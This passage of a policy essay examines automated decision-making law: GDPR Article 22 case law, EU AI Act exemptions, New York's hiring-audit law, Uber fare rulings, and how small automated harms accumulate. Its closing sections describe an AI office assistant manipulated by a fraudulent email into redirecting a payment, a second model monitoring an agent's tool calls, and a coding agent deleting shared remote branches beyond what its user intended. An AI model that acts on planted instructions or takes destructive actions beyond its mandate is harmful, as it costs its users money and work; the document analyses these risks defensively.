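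German legislators have tried to make scoring lawful even when it counts as a decision. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, is meant to provide the legal authorisation that the Wiesbaden court could not clearly find in the old law. Bitkom (2026), a German industry association, supported that aim but objected in February that the draft still did not provide legal certainty, and criticised its absolute ban on using address data.

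### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria adds

If a score is a decision, the company that produced it has to explain it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

When CK asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score indicating very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the profile actually used against her had led to the opposite conclusion. The score she received therefore gave her little basis for contesting the refusal.

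Because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, the agency had to explain any difference between the two results. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because she could not understand it.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could say that she failed because she had moved house three times in two years and would have passed with one move. If she had moved only once, she could then dispute the number.

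The ruling sets a stricter duty to explain for any agency whose score counts as a decision. The court did not revisit how strongly the agency's customer must rely on the score, or discuss whether losing a €10 phone contract is a significant effect, so both questions remain as the SCHUFA ruling left them.

The EU's AI Act, which has its own exemption for systems that perform only a "preparatory task", places a similar duty on organisations that use a high-risk system's output. Under Article 86, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes, they must explain the system's role in certain decisions they base on that output. An applicant does not have to prove that the output was itself a decision, but the organisation giving the explanation may again know little about how the system works.

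### Processes with several stages

Two years before the SCHUFA ruling, *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identified five complications in applying Article 22 to processes with several stages. All five can arise in the hiring example.

Human involvement may be adequate in general but absent for some of the people affected. An employer whose recruiter reads 900 of 1,000 applications involves a person far more than one whose recruiter reads 100, but this does not help the 100 applicants whom the software rejects on its own. The average level of human involvement therefore cannot show whether a particular person received a solely automated decision.

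Another complication is which step counts as the decision. The software scores each applicant, ranks the scores, cuts the list off after 100 names and sends the rejections. The decision could be the score, the cut-off or the rejection. If an outside company calculates the scores and the employer sets the cut-off, the answer also affects who has to comply with Article 22. The outside company may, by analogy with SCHUFA, be making decisions if the employer draws strongly on its scores.

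Binns and Veale also ask whether a step's "significance" depends on the effects it could have or only on those it does have. Suppose the applicant ranked 40th gets the job, although the ranking could have excluded her. If possible effects count, the ranking is significant for all 1,000 applicants, including her. Otherwise, it is significant only for those it harmed, and the employer cannot identify them until it has run the software.

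The German courts have since divided along similar lines. The Leipzig court relies on an abstract risk, which is a possible effect, while the Federal Court of Justice requires an actual effect before SCHUFA has to give the deeper explanation. Possible effects seem the better basis for a prohibition, because an organisation needs to know whether it may use a system before using it. The case for requiring an actual effect is stronger when someone claims damages, since a person who got the loan has usually lost nothing.

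The fourth complication is that an early automated step can rule out later outcomes, however much human input follows. The recruiter cannot invite someone whose application never arrives. The British government faced a similar dispute over software that sorted visa applications into groups. *When is a decision automated* quotes the government's defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The government stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, so no court ruled on the argument. The defence would depend on whether an application's group affected its chances, as it could if some groups went to officials who expected to refuse rather than to whichever office had free staff.

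Finally, focusing on the last step can hide the importance of earlier ones. An advertising system may have determined who saw the vacancy before the employer's software ranked anyone. The recruiter may also see the 100 applications in score order and read the third more generously than the 93rd. In a 2022 review of the article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt considered this perhaps the most significant of the five problems, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices available to the person at the end.

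Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic processes. The SCHUFA ruling resolved part of the second complication by allowing an early step to count as a decision. The German disputes over proof suggest that their doubt was otherwise justified, since these disputes arose even in one of the simpler multi-stage processes, a credit score followed by a bank's decision.

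### Whether every useful score becomes a decision

Critics of the SCHUFA ruling object that a test based on reliance turns almost every useful score into a regulated decision, since people buy scores in order to use them. CIPL's *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024) warns that a broad reading could include services that verify identities or screen for fraud and money laundering. A fraud score may determine within moments whether a payment goes through, and an accurate score protects the customer. CIPL wants courts to apply the ruling only to credit scoring cases with similar facts.

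The objection also has a basis in the wording of Article 22. Six months before the ruling, Davis and Schwemer (2023) argued in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* for a broad reading of "decision", under which having a human at the end of a process would not automatically take it outside the law. They acknowledged that this reading might make the word "solely" redundant. Legislators presumably had a reason for limiting the article to solely automated decisions, and a decision in which a person makes the final choice appears to be the obvious case they meant to exclude.

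The requirement of strong reliance partly answers both points. In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing infer that a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders give significant weight to other factors. Davis and Schwemer imagine a tool that finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. If the official reads those cases and often reaches a different conclusion, the tool's output remains preparatory. A score must also have a significant effect to count as a decision. A bank that uses credit scores only to study its customers while designing a new savings account does not decide anything about those customers.

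Boardman and Lölfing nevertheless question the ruling's premise, because credit agencies' contracts typically instruct lenders not to decide on the score alone. Such clauses are weak evidence of what lenders do. CIPL concedes that it is not uncommon for financial institutions to refuse a loan, at least initially, solely because of a low score. It also says that a score given "moderate weight" would fall outside the ruling, but admits that nobody has defined the term.

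The critics are right that many useful scores will count as decisions, at least where loans, homes or jobs depend on them. But Article 22 still permits such scores if an exception applies, and the people affected then receive safeguards. It is reasonable to regulate a score that settles whether someone gets a loan, even if another company sends the refusal. The safeguards can be awkward for fraud scores when a payment has to clear within seconds, but that doesn't mean a customer whose account a bank has wrongly frozen needs less protection than someone refused a loan.

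A more serious difficulty is that an agency's legal position depends on what its customers do. The same SCHUFA score may be a decision when sent to one bank and a preparatory step when sent to another. SCHUFA could require its customers to report how often they depart from its scores, but until a court sets a cut-off, it could not tell from those reports which scores count as decisions.

A lender can also, as CIPL suggests, obtain scores from several agencies, which reduces each agency's role in the decision. Suppose a bank automatically refuses everyone whose average score from three agencies falls below a limit. Perhaps none of the three scores is decisive, even though no person made the decision. Article 22 would still apply to the bank's automated refusal, but the applicant would again have to ask for an explanation from the bank, which does not know how the agencies calculated their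 scores.

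## When organisations classify their own systems

SCHUFA's legal position became clearer because a borrower who was refused a loan complained to a regulator and then went to court. Most classifications are never challenged this way. A bank, employer or software company decides for itself, usually before launch, whether its system crosses the significance threshold.

An organisation that classifies its own system has a financial reason to call it routine. Suppose that treating a company's recruitment software as consequential would cost €150,000 in documentation, testing and human review over the four years it stays on sale. If the fine for wrongly calling it routine is €1 million, the false classification saves money on average if the regulator has less than a 15% chance of discovering it.

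Few companies would calculate so coldly, but even honest companies notice some mistakes more readily than others. A company that wrongly treats routine software as consequential pays for unnecessary safeguards and will notice the expense. If it wrongly treats hiring software as routine, the harm falls on rejected applicants, who may not even know that software was involved, so the company seldom hears about the mistake.

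### The exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act leaves the first classification to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and essential services such as credit. Providers of systems intended for these uses must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties.

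Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, gives four grounds for doing so. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds examples of what would and would not qualify:

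| Ground | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Ranking the documents or labelling them "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
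| Preparatory task | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the claim |

One ground is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But the Commission wants all four read narrowly. The Act's term "preparatory task" covers much less than the preparatory steps in a loan or hiring process. For example, a credit score is a preparatory step if a loan officer makes the final decision, but it is not a "preparatory task" under the Act because it evaluates the applicant.

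The third ground allows a system the most influence over decisions. A system that compares finished decisions may prompt an official to reopen one, as long as a person properly reviews the case, including the evidence behind the original decision.

A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability or work performance, cannot be exempt on any ground. Software that sorts university applications by the level of study applied for can be exempt, but software that predicts which applicants will graduate cannot, even if it only adds the prediction to a file. Profiling people other than the applicants also rules out an exemption. According to the Commission, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

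Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from being classified as high-risk under the AI Act. Software that ranks job applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application, because the classification depends on the software's intended purpose. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is, for example, procedural or preparatory. Genuine human review can, however, take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

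Providers might also try dividing a system into parts that look harmless. For example, one module might extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job advertisement and a third sort the results. The first might count as a narrow procedural task on its own, but the Commission would assess all three together because their combined output influences who gets an interview. It would treat an agent the same way if the agent's linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

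A provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market. The Commission expects the document to describe the system's purpose, identify the ground for exempting it, and explain why it is on the high-risk list and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give its assessment to national authorities if they ask.

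Nobody has to approve the claim in advance. Authorities can evaluate the system later, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Until they do, the exemption also frees deployers from the duties that come with high-risk systems, so an employer that buys the software relies on the seller's judgement. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database, but does not say they must.

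### What applies now

As of December 2026, these classification rules do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the four grounds, the profiling rule and the duty to document unchanged.

The postponement does not cover the separate article on registration. But that duty applies only once a provider has used Article 6(3), so it is unclear whether it has any practical effect before December 2027.

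The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems. Legislators kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form so that providers no longer have to summarise their reasons. The public will be able to see which ground a provider has claimed, but only the authorities can demand the reasoning.

The amended Act also gives providers a reason to launch early. If a recruitment tool is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

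The Commission's guidelines were due by February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May. The final version is due by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. There is therefore no record yet of how providers use the exemptions. A New York City law that left a similar judgement to employers has been in operation for more than three years.

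### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and notify applicants. The law does not forbid employers from using a tool that performs badly in the audit.

A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, the city's rules recognised three ways in which this could happen:

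- The employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output alone.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Small changes in weighting can therefore decide whether the law applies. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%. The score outweighs each of the others, so the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 34%, 36% and 30%, the law no longer covers it, although the software is identical and nearly as influential. Many employers have probably never written down such percentages, which gives them considerable freedom in describing how they hire.

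In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

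### Why a missing notice proves nothing

The researchers could not conclude from these figures that employers were widely disobeying the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use hiring software, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not cover its tool. It might have sent the notice to applicants by email, which the law allows. But it might also have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law.

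Calculating a compliance rate would have required knowing how many employers used covered tools. If only the 14 employers that published audits used them, compliance with the audit duty was 100%, but if 140 employers did, it was 10%. Some of the 14 may not have been covered either, because cautious companies may publish audits that the law does not require. One employer in the study posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

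The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, but neither the researchers nor a rejected applicant could check.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. US employment lawyers often use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 80%. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors, several of whom had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Such a client might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day.

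### The comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells bias audits, report that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found minimal non-compliance. They say the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence.

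All 32 companies had published audits. The comparison shows that the department missed problems among employers that accepted that the law applied to them, but it did not include employers that had published no audits.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer instead. Even a perfect helpline would have been of limited use, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about.

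The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. That defence is weak, because a department that waits for complaints will find little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints and closer review of bias audits. It would not commit to looking for unreported violations or to investigating all 17 potential ones.

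The city has a similar problem with its own software. According to City & State (2026), a separate state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### Employers who misread their own process

The New York studies cannot show how many employers evade the law and how many misunderstand it. In March 2026 the ICO reported on recruitment with evidence from about 30 employers, and found that many did not recognise their own decisions as solely automated. The sample is too small to estimate a national rate, but the finding suggests that threatening larger fines would not be enough, since employers that don't think they make automated decisions have no reason to worry about the fines.

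When software discards 900 of 1,000 applications before a recruiter reads the rest, managers may see the software as a filter and only the recruiter's choice as a decision. An employer that makes this mistake is unlikely to provide the safeguards that UK law requires.

### Self-assessment and its alternatives

Requiring regulators to approve every classification would be slow and expensive. Suppose providers have claimed exemptions for 2,000 systems, and a regulator needs 20 hours to assess each one. The assessments would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people, who would also have to reassess products as providers changed them. A small company with a tool that only files documents might wait months for permission to sell it.

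The regulator would also have to start by asking the provider how the system works. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons describes the Commission's approach as "guided compliance", in which providers and authorities resolve doubtful cases through dialogue before launch. This makes good use of what providers know, but only if they raise the doubtful cases.

But neither the provider nor the deployer knows everything relevant. The software company knows what its model does but may not know how much weight a particular employer gives the score, and the employer usually cannot inspect the model or its training data. New York puts the legal duties on employers alone, partly because the city cannot regulate software companies based elsewhere.

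Registration lets organisations keep assessing their own systems but makes the results visible. If New York employers had to list every hiring tool they considered outside the law and explain why, the 23 replies to the researchers would have been public statements that others could challenge. An employer missing from the list would in effect be claiming to use no such tools, which is easier to disprove than a claim about how much weight a tool is given. The EU's register will do some of this, but without publishing the reasons. It will also omit systems whose providers decide that the high-risk list doesn't cover them at all.

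Lawmakers could also make the deployer prove that its tool was routine. The employer has records that the applicant lacks, such as how often recruiters departed from a ranking. Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on a similar imbalance when it made SCHUFA's influence on a refusal easier to prove. But a small employer might have to keep records for years to show that a minor tool did not matter. The rule would also help only applicants who bring a case, and they would first have to learn that the employer had used a tool.

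Outside audits are less promising if the employer decides whether it needs one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 audit reports under New York's law as of November 2024, from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An auditor could check an employer's claim that the law does not apply, but an employer that chooses and pays the auditor can look for one who agrees.

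Random checks by a regulator would avoid that conflict of interest and take far less work than approving everything. Checking 100 of the 2,000 exempted systems each year would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. If 3% of the classifications were wrong, a thorough check of 100 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Such checks would also change the calculation for the company that could save €150,000 by misclassifying its recruitment software. With a 5% chance of a check each year, the chance of at least one over four years is about 19%. If a check always exposed the false classification, the expected fine would be about €185,000, more than the cost of complying.

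The EU's authorities already have the power to evaluate exempted systems, and evaluating a random sample seems the best way to keep organisations honest without giving up the speed of self-assessment. The authorities would need a list to sample from, which is another reason to keep the register. But employers like those in the ICO's report would not appear on a list of claimed exemptions, because they did not think they had anything to exempt. To find them, a regulator would have to sample employers in general and ask each one how it rejects applicants.

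## How small automated decisions add up

A regulator who checked a single Uber fare would rarely find a significant effect. If the company's software offers a driver €12 for a trip that would once have paid €15, the driver loses €3. Over 2,400 such trips a year, the loss is €7,200. If the threshold for a significant effect applies to one decision at a time, Uber could correctly call each of those fares routine despite the total loss.

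Courts in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, have been dealing with versions of this problem since 2021.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

In the first cases, drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola asked how the companies' software managed them, because they wanted to prove that the companies were their employers. Their right to an explanation depended largely on whether the software's decisions had a legal or similarly significant effect.

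According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber's matching software groups nearby drivers and passengers and looks for the best pairings within the group. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why this affected them significantly. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the court reached a similar conclusion about Ola's system for assigning trips. The court did not find that matching was harmless, but the drivers had to show a significant effect, which is hard to do by pointing to one passenger who was matched with another driver.

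The drivers did succeed against Ola's penalties. Ola's software automatically imposed a deduction when it classified a ride as invalid, and the court found this significant because it affected the driver's rights under the contract with Ola. One deduction could cross the threshold when a year's allocation of trips had not, because drivers have a claim to the fare for a ride they have completed but no claim to future passengers.

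On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers, though it still required a significant effect. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš's commentary on the rulings, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions that meet all of Article 22's conditions. But the court applied the significant-effect requirement to Uber's pricing "taken as a whole". *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that supported the drivers, quotes the reasoning. Uber applies the system to every passenger, so the fares are "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", and together they determine what a driver can earn. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, assigning rides also met the test.

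The court required aggregated information about the factors the systems considered and the weight of each. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court saw no need to withhold everything when a partial explanation would protect those secrets. The court did not decide whether Uber was allowed to set fares this way, because the drivers had asked only for information about fares.

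### The 2026 collective action

The district court now has to consider that question, because a foundation set up by the campaigners filed a collective action against Uber's Dutch and American companies in September 2026. According to the published extract of the writ, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the action covers any driver who has completed at least one ride through the app since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* puts the number of drivers at about 241,000.

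The foundation argues that Uber sets fares and allocates rides without human involvement, that both processes significantly affect drivers, and that none of Article 22's exceptions applies. It wants the court to stop both processes and award compensation. It also objects to Uber's use of drivers' data to train its algorithms and to past transfers of that data to the United States. No driver would sue over €3, but a collective claim can be large enough to attract a litigation funder, and Litigation Finance Insider reports that this one has funding.

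The writ includes preliminary estimates by Oxera, an economics consultancy the foundation commissioned. The estimates cover drivers in two datasets whose hourly earnings fell after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies pay from trip to trip. The hourly figures come from TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, and the table's last row assumes 2,400 rides a year.

| | Netherlands | UK |
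|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers in the dataset who lost income | 48% | 66.7% |
| Their average loss per year | €7,508 | £5,337 |
| Their average fall in hourly pay, in real terms | €7.15 | £3.44 |
| Their average loss per ride | about €3.10 | about £2.20 |

The assumption of 2,400 rides a year is plausible for a part-time driver. *Gebruikers Uber-app, gemaakte trips, verdiensten en satisfactie*, a study by the Dutch research centre ROA, found that Uber drivers in Amsterdam were online for an average of 25 hours a week in 2022. A driver who kept those hours all year would need to average just under two rides an hour.

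The estimates need more caution. The foundation obtained the data through drivers' access requests, and drivers who suspect they are losing money may be more likely to file one. The averages also leave out everyone whose pay rose or stayed the same. A pricing system that only shifted income among drivers would leave about half of them worse off. The Dutch figure of 48% therefore does not by itself show that drivers as a group lost money, though the British figure is harder to explain as redistribution.

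Uber rejects the allegations. It says it calculates fares from information about the trip, such as its duration and destination, and does not adjust them to a driver's past behaviour. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2023 that Uber could better target trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, though that remark is more about which trips drivers are offered than about fares. Uber also says that dynamic pricing raises pay for unattractive trips and that drivers see the fare before they accept.

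The dispute also depends on the period over which Uber's cut is measured. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a University of Oxford study of trip data that British drivers had requested from Uber, found that the company's cut now varied from trip to trip and reached 50% on some. An Uber spokesman replied that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week". Both statements can be true, since a weekly average may hide a few trips with very high cuts. But the study also found that Uber's median cut rose in the year after dynamic pricing began, while Uber maintains that its share has been stable for years.

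### Whether a series of fares can count as one decision

Article 22 refers to "a decision" in the singular, and Uber's drivers can turn down any fare they dislike. The Court of Appeal's reasoning might also seem too broad. A taximeter helps determine a driver's income by applying a rule to every passenger, yet few people would call its readings a series of significant automated decisions.

Dynamic pricing software decides much more than a taximeter does. A person sets the taximeter's tariff, and drivers can read it before they start work. Uber used to pay drivers similarly, at fixed rates for time and distance. Under dynamic pricing, people design the model, but nobody chooses the fare for a particular trip, and drivers cannot work out in advance what a mile will earn them.

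Judging every fare separately would also make Article 22 easy to avoid. An employer that used software to cut someone's pay by €7,500 would clearly be making a significant decision. If the same cut spread over 2,400 fares counted as 2,400 insignificant decisions, the threshold would protect people paid by the month but not people paid by the fare. The Court of Appeal's approach is better for that reason, though it leaves open how many decisions have to be counted together and over what period.

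Safeguards designed for single decisions work poorly for such a series. At the €2 per review assumed for the office assistant's actions, checking a driver's 2,400 fares would cost €4,800. The reviewer would probably find nothing, because an offer of €12 does not look wrong on its own. Someone would have to examine the pricing model instead and compare what drivers earned over several months. An account deactivation is easier to review because a single decision can stop all of a driver's income from the app. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the Dutch regulator's August 2026 decision to impose a fine of nearly €825 million over such deactivations.

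### Small losses to one person

The expected loss from many decisions about the same person is the number of decisions multiplied by the average loss from each, counting gains as negative losses. An average loss of €3.10 over 2,400 rides comes to about €7,400. The total can also do more harm than the separate amounts suggest. Someone can lose €3 without noticing, but a year of such losses may leave them unable to replace their car when they need to.

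Gains matter because random errors mostly cancel out. If each fare were equally likely to be €3 too high or €3 too low, *m* would be zero, and after 2,400 independent fares a driver's income would typically be off by about €150 (€3 times the square root of 2,400). If every fare were instead €3 too low, the driver would lose €7,200.

A company can therefore detect this kind of harm only by comparing many decisions about the same person, or about people in similar circumstances, and looking for errors that consistently run in one direction.

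### One error across many people

Small losses can also add up across many people, even if each person is affected only once. The expected total loss is *N* × *p* × *L*, where *N* is the number of people, *p* is the chance that the error affects any one of them, and *L* is the loss to each person affected.

A benefits office might have software that miscalculates an allowance and underpays a quarter of its 200,000 claimants by €4 a month. Each loses at most €48 a year, and paying a caseworker €20 to check one claim would cost more than that claimant loses in four months. But together they lose €200,000 a month, so a €10,000 test of the software would cost less than they lose in two days. A threshold based on the effect on an individual would not justify that test, because it doesn't depend on how many people are affected.

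Many organisations may buy the same model, so its errors can also repeat from one organisation to the next. Imagine that 100,000 suitable candidates each apply to the same five employers, whose screening tools each wrongly reject 10% of suitable candidates. If the tools' errors are independent, all five employers will reject, on average, one of these candidates. If all five use the same tool in the same way, they will all reject the same 10,000.

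| | Five independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Suitable candidates rejected by all five employers | 1 | 10,000 |

Researchers call this reliance on a common model algorithmic monoculture. Independent and shared tools produce the same expected number of wrongful rejections, but being rejected by every employer does far more harm than losing one job to a mistake. If *E* is the extra harm of total exclusion, the expected extra harm is *N* × *p*⁵ × *E* with independent tools and *N* × *p* × *E* with a shared one.

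Real cases usually fall between the two columns. Tools from different companies may have been trained on similar data and share some errors, while employers that buy the same tool may set different cut-offs. Credit agencies create the same risk, since one wrong entry in a person's file can lead to them being refused a loan, a phone contract and a flat.

A shared model can still be the better choice on average. If it halved the error rate to 5%, the total number of wrongful rejections would fall to 25,000, and correcting one fault would help applicants at all five employers. But all five employers would wrongly reject the same 5,000 candidates, compared with one candidate under the less accurate independent tools. Each employer would see its own hiring improve and, under its significance threshold, would have no reason to ask what the other four were using.

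The candidates might be able to ask each employer for human review under Article 22, but each reviewer would see only one rejection and could reasonably assume that the candidate had other chances.

### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Adding up the losses from separate steps fails when the steps cause a loss only in combination, because the sum is zero. The expected loss from the chain of steps is *q* × *L*, where *q* is the probability that the whole chain occurs and *L* is the loss from the combination.

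The office assistant could produce such a chain by handling an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and announces a new contact address. The assistant updates the address book, writes to the new address to confirm the supplier's bank details, and saves the account number it receives. None of these steps moves any money. At the end of the month, it asks an employee to approve the supplier's usual €15,000 invoice. The employee recognises the name and the amount and approves the payment, which goes to a fraudster.

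If 1% of such emails are fraudulent and half of the frauds succeed, *q* is 0.5% and the expected loss is €75 per email. A check that assessed each of the first three tool calls separately would estimate almost no loss, and surveys that classify tool calls one at a time have the same limitation. The payment went through an approval gate, but the request showed only the payee and the amount. The employee also needed to know that the account number had changed two weeks earlier.

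### Counting totals

EU payment law limits one kind of accumulation by using a running total. Payment providers normally have to authenticate a customer with two independent proofs of identity, such as a card and a PIN. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, they may skip this for an online payment of up to €30, but only if the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the corresponding limits are €50, €150 and five payments. Someone who steals a card can therefore make only a few €45 purchases before needing the PIN.

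If a company required approval only for payments above €500, its AI office assistant could pay a €5,000 invoice in ten equal instalments without asking anyone. Adding a €1,500 limit on total payments since the last approval would stop the fourth instalment. The approval request would have to list the three earlier payments. Otherwise, the employee might approve what looks like a minor €500 expense and unknowingly reset the total, allowing three more instalments without approval.

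This works partly because euros are a common unit. Ten payments of €500 add up to €5,000 whether the assistant spends the money on software or furniture. Uber's fares are also in euros, but a driver's loss is the difference between the actual fare and what the driver would otherwise have earned. Software can record the fare, but the other amount requires an estimate like Oxera's, which Uber can dispute. Even a total in money may therefore depend on an agreed baseline.

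The company must also choose a time window. A weekly limit of €1,500 would allow the assistant to spend €78,000 a year in regular small payments. An annual limit of €78,000 would catch slow overspending only at the end of the year and let the assistant spend the whole amount in one afternoon. Using both limits would help, but the assistant would need to request approval more often in expensive but ordinary weeks.

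Finally, the total has to cover every route that can lead to the harm. The EU's contactless limits apply to each payment card separately, so a thief who steals two cards has two allowances. Similarly, if a company runs five assistants with separate limits of €1,500, together they can spend €7,500 without anyone's approval. A shared total would solve this within the company if all five assistants reported each payment before making it, rather than at the end of the day.

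Sharing totals between companies is much harder. To find candidates whom one hiring model rejected everywhere, somebody would have to combine the records of every employer that used it. The model's supplier might already hold those records, but a central list of repeatedly rejected applicants would be a serious privacy risk, and employers might be tempted to consult it. A regulator could instead test the model on sample applications and ask the supplier how many employers use it. This would reveal much of the risk of candidates being rejected everywhere, without identifying them.

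### Harms without a common unit

WIE International's claim against Uber also seeks compensation for constant surveillance and for drivers' uncertainty about how their behaviour affects their pay. A running total cannot measure these harms. Uber could count the trips it tracks, but no specific number marks the point where ordinary record-keeping becomes oppressive, and two drivers with identical records might experience the surveillance very differently.

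To detect discrimination in a hiring tool, an auditor has to compare rejection rates between groups, which requires knowing each applicant's group. A tool that rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants may treat everyone equally, while one that rejects 50 may reject nearly all of them because of their ethnicity. Counting rejections would draw attention to the first tool, even if only the second discriminates.

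Pieces of private information can also reveal more together than they do separately. A postcode, a date of birth and an employer's name may each fit thousands of people but together identify one person. A company could limit its assistant to 500 personal records an hour, which would interrupt bulk copying of the customer database but wouldn't stop the assistant from combining two records that together reveal a colleague's illness.

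The fraudulent change of bank details likewise involves the same three tool calls as a genuine one. Once the company recognises the harmful combination, it can block it, for example by holding payments to any supplier whose account number changed in the past 30 days until someone has phoned that supplier. The next harmful combination would need another rule, and someone would have to think of that combination first.

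## How a basic task becomes consequential while an agent carries it out

In the bank-details fraud, the steps did no harm until they combined, but in other tasks a single step is serious even though the request sounded trivial. When someone asks an agent to tidy up, cancel or share something, they describe a goal, and the agent chooses the commands, files and recipients. An employer's decision to label the request as routine is therefore a poor guide to how serious those choices will be.

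Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Its programming agent, Claude Code, writes and runs code on a developer's computer, and Anthropic logs cases in which the agent did something its user had not intended. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several of these cases. Auto mode is a setting in which a second AI model checks the riskier tool calls in place of a person. Anthropic picked the examples to show what auto mode would block, so they illustrate how tasks go wrong but not how often.

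### Vague instructions

Programmers keep separate versions of a project in branches. A local branch is on one person's computer, while a remote branch is on a server that colleagues usually share. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

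Anthropic's log of past incidents records that the agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, although the company does not say how much work anyone lost. A colleague who still has a copy of a deleted branch can restore it, but only after someone notices the loss, and some branches have no other copy.

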